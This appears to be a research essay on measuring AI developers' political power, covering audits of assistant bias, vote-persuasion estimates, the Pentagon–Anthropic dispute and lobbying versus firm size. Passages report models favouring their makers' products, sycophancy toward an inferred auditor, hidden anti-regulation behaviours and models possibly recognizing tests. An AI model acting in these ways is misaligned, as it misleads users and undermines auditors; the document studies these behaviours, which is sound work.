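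The two audits agree about Anthropic and roughly agree about Google, but the evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Betley and colleagues found no bias in OpenAI's models on the investment and job questions. But when they asked OpenAI's coding agent to pick the best of several answers, on one of two sets of questions it preferred answers labelled as coming from an OpenAI model to those labelled as coming from a comparable Claude model, although one model had written them all. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank developers, because they designed most of them by testing Claude first. Neither audit shows that a company intended the bias. Finke and Casper suggest that it could instead be a side effect of training, or a goal that a model developed by itself. In their tests, the newest model was the least biased at all four companies with a significant bias. Developers may be fixing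 the problem, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

Some slants could favour the whole industry, and comparing developers with each other would miss them. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models estimated salaries about 10 per cent higher for jobs with AI-related titles than for otherwise identical jobs.

There seems to be no published audit of whether the assistants people use every day slant their answers about AI regulation, although a scoring rule for one exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a model to score answers from 0 to 100 for opposition to AI regulation, but it applies the rule to models that have this slant as a known hidden behaviour. The rule also gives 0 to both balanced and pro-regulation answers, so it would miss an assistant that argued for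 rules its developer wanted.

A better audit would use cases where developers disagree, such as the rival Illinois bills that Anthropic and OpenAI backed. Researchers could ask each company's assistant to compare the bills and check whether it favors its maker's bill more than other assistants do. They should test the product the public uses, because its system prompt can change the result. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, the prompt from Anthropic's app often greatly reduced Claude's bias.

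A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that when models were asked which answer the person behind a standard audit question wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic-leaning one 75 per cent of the time. An audit that uses a single wording therefore partly measures a model's guess about the auditor. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the same question in the voices of different people, such as a trade unionist, a software executive and a pupil doing homework.

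### Combining reach and effect

A rough estimate of a developer's capacity to move votes multiplies the number of voters V, the share r who use its assistant for politics, and the average shift d among those users:

N = V × r × d

If 20 per cent of 100 million voters use one assistant for politics and it produces a shift of 1 percentage point among them, N is 100,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 200,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of voters. If they all switch sides in a two-way vote, the lead changes by twice that, or 0.4 points. The 1-point shift comes from Velez and colleagues' covert experiment. It is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40 per cent who never saw an argument, so multiplying by the share of users exposed would adjust for exposure twice.

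The table changes the assumptions. The last two rows build on the one-in-twenty row.

| Assumption | People moved | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 20% use the assistant for politics, 1-point shift | 200,000 | 0.2% |
| 8% use it for politics | 80,000 | 0.08% |
| Half of users already support the developer's side | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Shift of 3.7 points, the top of the confidence interval | 740,000 | 0.74% |
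| Shift of −1.6 points, the bottom of the interval | −320,000 | −0.32% |
| Every user has an openly persuasive conversation (21 points) | 4.2 million | 4.2% |
| One user in twenty has such a conversation | 210,000 | 0.21% |
| One in twenty, but months before the vote | about 30,000 | 0.03% |
| One in 125 has such a conversation | about 34,000 | 0.03% |

The 8 per cent row uses the share of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. This covers all chatbots, so the share for any one assistant would be lower. The third row corrects for the design of the experiment, in which Velez and colleagues' assistant argued against whatever each user believed. A developer that wanted one particular result would gain votes only from people who did not already support it.

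The result depends most on how many people have an openly persuasive conversation. If about one user in twenty does, the effect is as large as eight weeks of covert argument aimed at everyone. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, suggests that such conversations are rare. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. At those rates, people who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would average 0.4 conversations about elections, and about one in 125 of them would ask how to vote (80 × 0.0001 = 0.008). The table's final row uses the one-in-125 rate. Requests may become more frequent just before polling day, and the people who make them are probably more interested in politics and harder to persuade.

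The second-last row assumes that about 14 per cent of the effect remains, as Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months. The formula also leaves out competing assistants, which could push users the other way, and everything voters hear from friends, campaigns and the press after talking to a chatbot. A developer's capacity is therefore better reported as a range, with the assumptions stated, than as a single number.

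### Capacity without evidence of use

A developer can object that these figures describe only what it could do, and that capacity is not power without evidence of use. Bachrach and Baratz's warning about the sentry's gun supports the objection. The formula would also give a high N for any popular service that could carry a political message, including a weather app, so a high N is not evidence of wrongdoing. The audits found that answers about scandals and investments favoured developers, but they did not test whether any developer had tried to change an election result.

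Regulators often have to judge a company's capacity for influence in advance. Britain's competition authority assessed what Murdoch's family could do with Sky News before it owned the channel outright, because the harm might have been impossible to undo afterwards. Similarly, if an AI developer swung an election, its allies could end up in charge of the agencies that regulate it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, and recommends acting early because nobody may recognize the point of no return. But it classes AI companies' influence as a reversible obstacle, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, so on this account the case for early action is weaker for influence than for the technology itself.

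Whether the reply succeeds depends on what a regulator wants to do with the estimate. Capacity alone is enough to justify requiring audits and access to data, which are a small burden on an innocent developer. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly over time. Breaking up a company or punishing it for manipulation should require evidence that the company used that capacity. The DSA roughly follows this division, since reach alone triggers the duty to assess risks.

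The objection fails in cases of anticipated reactions, where officials give way because they fear what a developer with a large audience could do. Researchers can look for such cases by asking officials whether they considered the risk and by comparing how ministers treat developers with large and small audiences when the companies want the same thing.

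## Measuring how far governments depend on a developer

A developer may also have structural power, where officials give way to it because their own agency cannot work without its product. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. That dependence grows with how much the second party wants what the first controls, and shrinks if the second can get the same thing elsewhere. A researcher can therefore estimate a developer's structural power from what a government would lose if the developer left.

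### Five indicators and their sources

A developer's share of an agency's AI spending is the easiest indicator to calculate. In the United States, USAspending.gov lists federal contracts by agency and recipient. But agencies often buy models through cloud companies, resellers and defence contractors, and the records then list the intermediary as the recipient. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work, through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Researchers should also use the money committed under a contract rather than its announced maximum, such as the "up to" $200 million in the two-year Pentagon agreement Anthropic won in July 2025. Even accurate spending figures can understate dependence. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic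 each agreed to offer their assistants to federal agencies for a nominal $1, so an agency whose whole staff relied on one of them might show almost no spending.

How much a government uses a developer's models is a better guide to its dependence than how much it spends on them. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, and a researcher can count how many run on one developer's models. The inventories leave out national security systems and do not always name the supplier. Counting use cases also gives equal weight to a meeting-notes tool and a system that screens benefit claims. The number of requests staff send to each model would be more informative. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, runs a shared platform called USAi that should be able to supply these figures.

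A rival should count as a qualified alternative only if it has clearance for the same data, can do the same task and runs on a different developer's model. FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, lists the products it has approved and at what level. Approval doesn't measure how well a product does a given task, and classified work needs further clearance. Anthropic's clearance to support Top Secret projects took 18 months of vetting.

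The time and cost of switching are the most informative measures of dependence, but agencies document them worst. The Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center. Contracts provide some evidence because they set notice periods and specify who owns the data and any customized model. An agency can also test switching by running a week of real work on a second model and recording what fails.

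To measure how far an agency depends on a developer for technical advice, a researcher can count how many of the technical claims behind the agency's main AI decisions were tested by someone outside the developer. The evidence is in evaluation reports, lists of staff on loan and meeting records, but agencies publish little of it. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has evaluated models such as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the Wilson Center could not establish how agencies use the results. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, before letting anyone outside the company use it, so they could not yet test what they heard. People involved in talks at the White House in March 2026 said that the company's leaders had called the system an "unstoppable weapon".

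The last indicator is the investment and jobs a developer promises or delivers. Researchers can find the amounts in company announcements, subsidy records and land leases, and regional budgets show whether officials are already counting on the tax revenue. Researchers should record promised and completed projects separately. A year after the US AI Action Plan, for example, the Wilson Center found selected sites and funding programmes but no completed data centres. Records don't show how much officials fear losing a project, so researchers have to interview the officials.

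Agreements between governments and developers can fill some gaps in all five indicators. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Neither is legally binding, but both name the areas in which the government hopes to use the company's technology. For each agreement, a researcher can record what each side provides, what happens when an introductory price ends, and how much notice either side must give.

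### Two agencies with the same bill

Suppose two agencies each pay a developer $10 million a year, half of what each spends on AI. Agency A uses the model to draft letters, on a platform that also offers two rivals, and could switch in one month for $0.2 million. Agency B has built the model into the system that checks benefit claims. Clearing a new supplier and rebuilding the system would take two years and cost $6 million. Either agency would lose $1 million for every month without a working model. If the developer withdrew without notice, the agency's loss would be

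L = T × d + C

where T is the time to switch in months, d is the monthly loss and C is the cost of switching. Agency A would lose 1 × 1 + 0.2 = $1.2 million and Agency B 24 × 1 + 6 = $30 million. The developer would lose something as well. If it makes $4 million a year in profit on each contract and needs two years to replace the customer, it loses $8 million either way.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
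|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to the developer | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's share of AI spending | 50% | 50% |
| Time to switch | 1 month | 24 months |
| Agency's loss if they part | $1.2 million | $30 million |
| Developer's loss if they part | $8 million | $8 million |

Suppose that both agencies want an audit of the model, worth $5 million to each, and the developer threatens to leave if they insist. Agency A would lose less than $5 million if the developer left, so it can insist on the audit. Agency B would lose $30 million, so it may never ask for one. It could still insist, because leaving would cost the developer $8 million, but the developer might leave anyway if it fears that other customers will demand audits too.

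Agency B depends on the developer partly because of how it bought the model. A contract clause requiring the developer to keep supplying the agency for six months would cut the gap to 18 months and the loss to $24 million. If Agency B had also cleared a second supplier in advance and could rebuild its system in those six months, it would lose only the $6 million cost of switching. The estimate is most sensitive to T, which officials may exaggerate to protect a supplier they like, so a researcher should also ask the agency's engineers and a rival firm to estimate it.

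### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Estimates like these remain guesses until a government and a developer have a dispute. In the best documented case, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

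In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to allow "all lawful uses" before Claude could run on the department's internal AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company wanted assurances on both points and the government rejected any restrictions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

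On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

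The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

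Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military systems. Anthropic challenged its use in a federal court in California, which blocked the government's measures in March. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under that law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

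### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It held that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had labeled it a supply-chain risk when it did not fit the law's definition of one. The government had offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

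On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one, relying on Anthropic's control over its own product. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges held that this counts as manipulation because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had objected that it has no remote off switch. The majority answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic will have shaped each one in training.

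By this reasoning, a firm's ability to influence its models is itself a risk to national security. Every developer trains its models, so the argument could apply to any company that keeps a restriction officials dislike. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty.

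The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. They do conflict on why the government acted. To decide that, each court had to guess what would have happened under different circumstances, much as Dahl's definition of power requires. The D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term, so the judges took the refusal to be the cause.

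The California court pointed out that the same restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon vetted, paid and praised Anthropic. Nobody in the department had called the company a risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A supplier that refused the same term quietly would show whether the department was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity, but neither court had such a comparison.

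The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). That court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

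### Who needed whom

The president's order showed how quickly dozens of offices could do without one supplier. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days, which suggests that it had built Claude more deeply into its work. The evidence is rough because switching a tool off is easier than replacing it, and the court records do not show how much work the civilian agencies lost.

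Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests dependence, since a government has little reason to compel the supply of something it can easily buy elsewhere. But within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon, according to a news report in the California case file. A developer's leverage over a government therefore depends on whether its rivals will accept the terms it refuses.

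Anthropic depended on the government much more than its Pentagon contract suggested. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Most of the threatened loss came from other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic made the revenue forecast in a lawsuit, so it may be high.

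A researcher can record the dispute as a list of demands and outcomes.

| Who wanted what | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every limit on use | Anthropic dropped most and kept two |
| Anthropic wanted the two limits in its contract | The Pentagon refused and excluded Claude |
| The president wanted all agencies to stop using Claude | Many did within days, until a court blocked the order in March |
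| Hegseth wanted contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic | Some began looking for alternatives, but government lawyers later said contractors could use Claude for other work |
| The Pentagon wanted six more months of service | Amodei had already offered to help with a handover |

The government lawyers' statement appears in a note by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, officials and contractors kept using Claude after the March injunction.

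Neither side made the other accept its position on the two limits. In Dahl's terms, each had little power over the other on that clause, although the government could do far more damage. The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

The dispute also suggests that officials who depend on a supplier don't always defer to it. Part of the Pentagon's case was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. Officials reacted to what the company might do, as the rule of anticipated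 reactions predicts, but they cut it off instead of deferring. An agency in Agency B's position could hardly have done that, so fear of a supplier probably makes officials defer when switching is slow and retaliate when it is quick.

### The levers that governments hold

Governments can exclude a developer from public contracts, attach conditions to those contracts, or restrict what the developer exports. In June 2026, the US administration used an export control to limit non-US persons' access to an Anthropic model, which affected private customers whom procurement rules would not cover.

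Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a state that controls the supply can hold back a developer's next model. It has much less control over an existing model, which can run on a few chips.

In principle, ownership gives a government the most direct control over a company. But a shareholding alone does not prove control. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel without getting a seat on the board. In an extreme case, which Gautam Mukunda recounts in ThePrint, Britain nationalized the East India Company after the rebellion of 1857. The company was a private firm that had governed much of India with an army of about 260,000.

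To record power in both directions, a researcher can keep a register for each pair of government and developer. Each entry describes one way to pressure the other side, who holds that power, what each side would lose if it were used, and whether the holder has used it or threatened to. The register should separate powers to stop a company from doing something from powers to make it act. The Pentagon quickly excluded Claude but never carried out its threat to compel supply, so there is stronger evidence that the US government can refuse a developer's product than that it can force a developer to supply one.

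The register should list each side's losses separately, because the difference between them hides how much is at stake. A government and a developer that would each lose $30 million by parting have a net dependence of zero, and so do a government and a developer that would lose nothing. The first pair will bargain carefully, while either side of the second can walk away. The register should also count only the kinds of pressure that the particular government can apply. Many countries can stop buying from an American developer, but few can restrict its chip supply or its exports.

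### Whether governments can still restrain developers

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He lists society's dependence on AI as a political obstacle that is difficult to reverse, and expects it to worsen the problem of companies' influence. Barnett also expects control over chips to become a weaker means of restraint, because better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training took the same amount of time, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years at the slower rate, or about 28 after two years at the faster one.

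The chip argument is about control over the technology rather than the power of the companies that build it. If many groups could train a capable model on a few dozen chips, governments would find AI harder to regulate, but they would have more suppliers to choose from, and each developer would have less leverage. The argument about dependence is more directly relevant to developers, though the paper includes few measurements of it. The history of the East India Company gives it some support. According to Mukunda, almost one in four members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned shares in the company or were on its payroll. The company ruled much of India for about a century before the state took over.

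The events of 2026 support the opposite view, that states remain more powerful than developers. The US government threatened billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue over a single contract clause, and months later restricted access to one of its models. The appeals court gave the executive wide freedom to exclude suppliers on national security grounds. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic could have done comparable damage to the government.

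That evidence comes from an unusually strong state. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and influences the supply of chips, and the Pentagon had another supplier on the day it broke with Anthropic. Even so, a court struck down much of what the government did, and its agencies were soon asking for the company's next model. A country that had only one cleared supplier and needed two years to switch to another would find the same threats much harder to carry out.

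The two views predict different trends, so the indicators can help test them. The case that governments are losing control gets stronger if switching suppliers takes agencies longer each year and fewer rivals have clearance. It gets weaker if agencies switch faster or carry out their threats without serious losses. Few governments have begun to collect these figures. An agency could start by estimating, each time it renews an AI contract, how many months it would need to replace the supplier.

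## Checking that the measures are not market size under another name

Large companies tend to hire more lobbyists, reach more people and win more government contracts than small ones. A ranking of AI developers by political power may therefore only rank them by size. To rule this out, researchers have to show that their measure can give different results from measures of market position, and that it predicts political outcomes that a firm's size does not. Psychologists, who face the same problem with overlapping tests of ability and personality, call these properties discriminant and incremental validity.

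A measure of political power needs to differ from revenue and also have predictive value. For example, a measure defined as a thousandth of revenue would rank companies exactly as revenue does, while a random number for each company would usually give a different ranking but could not predict anything.

Some of the measures can clearly differ from market position. Prat's index gave News Corp considerable power over elections when American media markets were unconcentrated, and two agencies that pay a developer the same amount can depend on it to very different degrees. It is harder to establish whether such differences predict anything about politics. Lobbying is the easiest measure to test first, because the same kind of figure exists for every large American firm.

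### Six firms in two rankings

The table ranks six firms by federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, as Issue One counted it, and by revenue in 2025. Revenue for the four listed companies comes from their annual reports, and their financial years end in different months. OpenAI's figure comes from press reports. Anthropic's covers only January to September 2025. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Anthropic's revenue for the same months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 1,200 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about $2.6 billion for the 2025 period. The missing quarter is too small to change Anthropic's rank.

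| Firm | Lobbying (US$ million) | Rank | Revenue (US$ billion) | Rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.0 | 1 | 201 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Alphabet | 5.3 | 2 | 403 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 3.0 | 3 | 282 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 4 | 2.6 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 5 | 216 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n firms,

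ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120 / 210 = 0.43. Bigger firms tend to lobby more, but the two rankings match only loosely.

Even that conclusion is too strong. Six firms can be ranked in 720 different orders, and 151 of those (21 per cent) would give a correlation of 0.43 or higher, so a result like this would turn up about one time in five if lobbying were unrelated to size. ρ would have to be at least 0.83 for that probability to fall below one in twenty. A standard approximation, which is unreliable for so few cases, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The data are therefore compatible both with lobbying that follows size almost perfectly and with lobbying that falls as size grows.

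Small changes also change ρ a lot. Nvidia outspent OpenAI by only $50,000, and if OpenAI had spent slightly more than Nvidia, ρ would be 0.31. Dropping Meta raises ρ to 0.7. Moving Nvidia to the top of the size ranking, where its market value might put it, lowers ρ to 0.14. The size ranking goes out of date quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter, more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. If Anthropic ranked above OpenAI, ρ would be 0.54.

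The choice of lobbying count matters less here. CNBC's count, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), puts the six firms in the same order as Issue One's, so ρ doesn't change.

Revenue is only a rough measure of market power. Most of Microsoft's and Alphabet's sales have little to do with AI models, and a firm can have high sales in a competitive market without having much market power. A fuller check would repeat the comparison with market shares and markups.

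### Comparing firms of equal size

Dividing lobbying by revenue is a crude way to adjust for company size. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and took in about $16.2 billion, which is roughly $220 of lobbying per million dollars of revenue. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. At its second-quarter rate of lobbying, Nvidia would spend about $11 per million. By this ratio, Anthropic seems about twenty times as politically active as Nvidia.

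But lobbying rarely grows in step with sales, because a company needs a Washington office and a few experienced people whatever its size. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew about thirteenfold in a year, while its lobbying in the first two quarters of 2026 was only between two and about four times what it had been a year before. Dividing lobbying by revenue therefore makes almost any small firm look intensely political.

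With a large sample, a researcher can estimate how much firms of a given size usually spend and then look at the difference. The usual equation is

log L = a + b × log S + e

where L is lobbying, S is size, b describes how quickly lobbying rises with size, and e is the part of a firm's lobbying that its size does not predict. Suppose the data give b = 0.5, so that a firm with a hundred times the revenue spends ten times as much. A firm with $1 billion in revenue would spend $0.4 million and one with $100 billion would spend $4 million. If the small firm actually spends $1.6 million and the large one $1 million, the small firm spends four times what its size predicts and the large one a quarter.

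The researcher predicts political outcomes from revenue, then includes the part of lobbying that revenue doesn't predict. If the prediction doesn't improve, lobbying adds no information about political outcomes beyond what revenue provides.

A simpler test compares pairs of firms that want opposite things. Suppose a researcher finds 40 decisions on which two developers disagreed. In 28 of them, the larger developer also spent more on lobbying, so the outcomes cannot show whether size or spending mattered. The Action Plan's support for open models belongs in this group, because Meta was both larger than Anthropic and a bigger spender. The other 12 decisions are more useful because the smaller firm spent more. If the bigger spender won nine of those, the probability of doing at least that well by tossing a coin would be about 7 per cent, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

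The samples needed are larger than the AI industry can easily supply. A researcher needs about 40 firms to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.43, and nearly 200 for a correlation of 0.2. Adding other technology companies or following the same firms over many years would help. Most firms also spend nothing on lobbying, and zero has no logarithm, so the researcher should treat whether a firm lobbies and how much it spends as separate questions.

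The leftover e isn't a measure of political power either, because it contains everything that affects lobbying apart from size, including the threats a firm faces and how much it sells to the state. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, spent $4.18 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, more than three times what Nvidia spent. Lockheed sells less in a year than Nvidia does in a quarter, but the government is its main customer. Comparisons are therefore safer within one industry.

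### How each kind of power can produce the other

Economists have good reasons to expect market power and political power to go together. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales described a "Medici vicious circle", named after the Florentine banking family, in which money buys political power and political power brings in more money. He thought the strength of this effect depends on conditions outside the market.

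*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tested one direction of this relationship, from market power to political power, by examining how lobbying changed when American companies merged. Mergers are useful because they reduce competition on a known date. But a merged company is larger than either of its predecessors and might lobby more for that reason alone.

"Political Power and Market Power" treats firms that would eventually merge as a single unit from the beginning, so that a merger doesn't look like growth. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $10 billion and spend $1 million on lobbying every half-year. The unit has revenue of $20 billion and spends $2 million. After the merger its revenue is still about $20 billion, so if its lobbying rises to $2.5 million, size can't explain the increase. The study covered about 15,000 companies, mostly listed,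 from 1999 to 2017. It held each unit's total revenue constant and allowed for industry trends and for how the unit's lobbying usually varied over the election cycle.

After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent. Units that merged at some point spent about $334,000 per half-year and those that never did spent $21,000, but much of that gap existed because the merging firms were bigger, so simply comparing the two groups would have exaggerated the link. The chance that a firm would start its own lobbying operation for the first time rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Campaign donations rose by $4,000 to $10,000, though this result was not significant in every version of the analysis. Lobbying increased more when the merging firms were large and when they came from the same industry, as one would expect if reduced competition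 was the cause.

Companies choose when to merge, and one that expects a regulatory fight might both merge and lobby because of it. Cowgill and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis based on economy-wide merger waves that affected some firms more than others, and it also suggested that mergers raise lobbying. They found little sign that firms lobbied more just before a merger to get it approved, and no increase in the political risks that executives discussed with investors afterwards. The evidence that mergers raise lobbying is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that the extra lobbying changed any policy.

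Their explanation is that competitors waste part of what they win from regulators. In their model, two firms sell the same product at a price P = A + R − Q, where A stands for the size of the market, Q is total output, and R is the value of favourable regulation, such as a barrier against new entrants. Each unit costs 1 to make. The regulator would prefer R = 0 and loses wR²/2 by departing from it, so the firms have to lobby enough to make up that loss. The resulting levels of regulation are

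R = 4(A − 1) / (9w − 4) with two firms

R = (A − 1) / (2w − 1) after they merge

If A = 10 and w = 2, R rises from 2.57 to 3, and the lobbying needed to obtain it rises 36 per cent, from 6.6 to 9. The merged firm has more reason to pay for lobbying because it keeps all of the benefit, whereas two rivals would compete some of it away through lower prices.

This result depends on both firms wanting the same regulation. If a market leader and a challenger lobby against each other, a merger removes their reason to do so, and lobbying may fall. AI developers often disagree about regulation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over the Illinois bills, so a merger between two developers could reduce lobbying while increasing market power.

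*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models how market power and political power increase each other, up to a point. As ProMarket explains, a policymaker can favour one firm over its competitors, and the firm's market position affects how much that favour is worth. A firm far ahead of its rivals needs less protection, so a policymaker who gains from providing it has a reason to keep some competition alive. Callander and colleagues still see this as a problem, because the policymaker manages competition to protect the incumbent, which reduces innovation.

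If political power rises with market power and then levels off or falls, the straight-line equation above would predict too much lobbying for the largest firms and make them look politically weak. A researcher can check for this by comparing firms of similar size.

### Whether the two can be separated

Some people would conclude that measuring political power separately is a mistake. Stanford GSB (2023) reports that Callander thinks treating markets without politics is a useful simplification, but that it ignores the influence a firm gains as it comes to dominate its market. Holding size constant can also hide the political power a researcher is trying to measure. Suppose a developer's lobbying wins an export licence that adds $20 billion to its sales. A year later, an analyst compares it with other firms of its new size and finds nothing unusual about its influence, because the sales it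 gained by lobbying are already counted in its size. Market value is an even worse measure of size for this purpose, since investors include expected political favours in the share price.

This is a serious problem, but researchers can reduce it by measuring size before the political contest begins, which works better for young firms. Alphabet and Microsoft have been lobbying for decades, so their size in any recent year reflects the effects of earlier lobbying.

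The evidence also shows that market power and political power are only loosely linked. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), cited by Cowgill and colleagues, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Of the companies that Cowgill and colleagues studied, 84 per cent never lobbied, and very few set up their own lobbying operation for the first time even after a merger. The claim that each kind of power increases the other also makes sense only if they are two different things, and researchers can measure two things separately even when one largely causes the other.

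The argument that political and market power are inseparable is therefore best treated as a reason to report a firm's size beside every measure of its political power and to be careful about timing, not as a reason to stop measuring political power.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

A company with very few staff but a lot of political power would show that political power is not just size. The best-known apparent example comes from the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June, the European Parliament proposed binding obligations for developers of general-purpose models. In December, after 36 hours of talks with member states, negotiators dropped most of these obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. Some transparency duties remained, and only models trained with very large amounts of computing power faced stricter rules.

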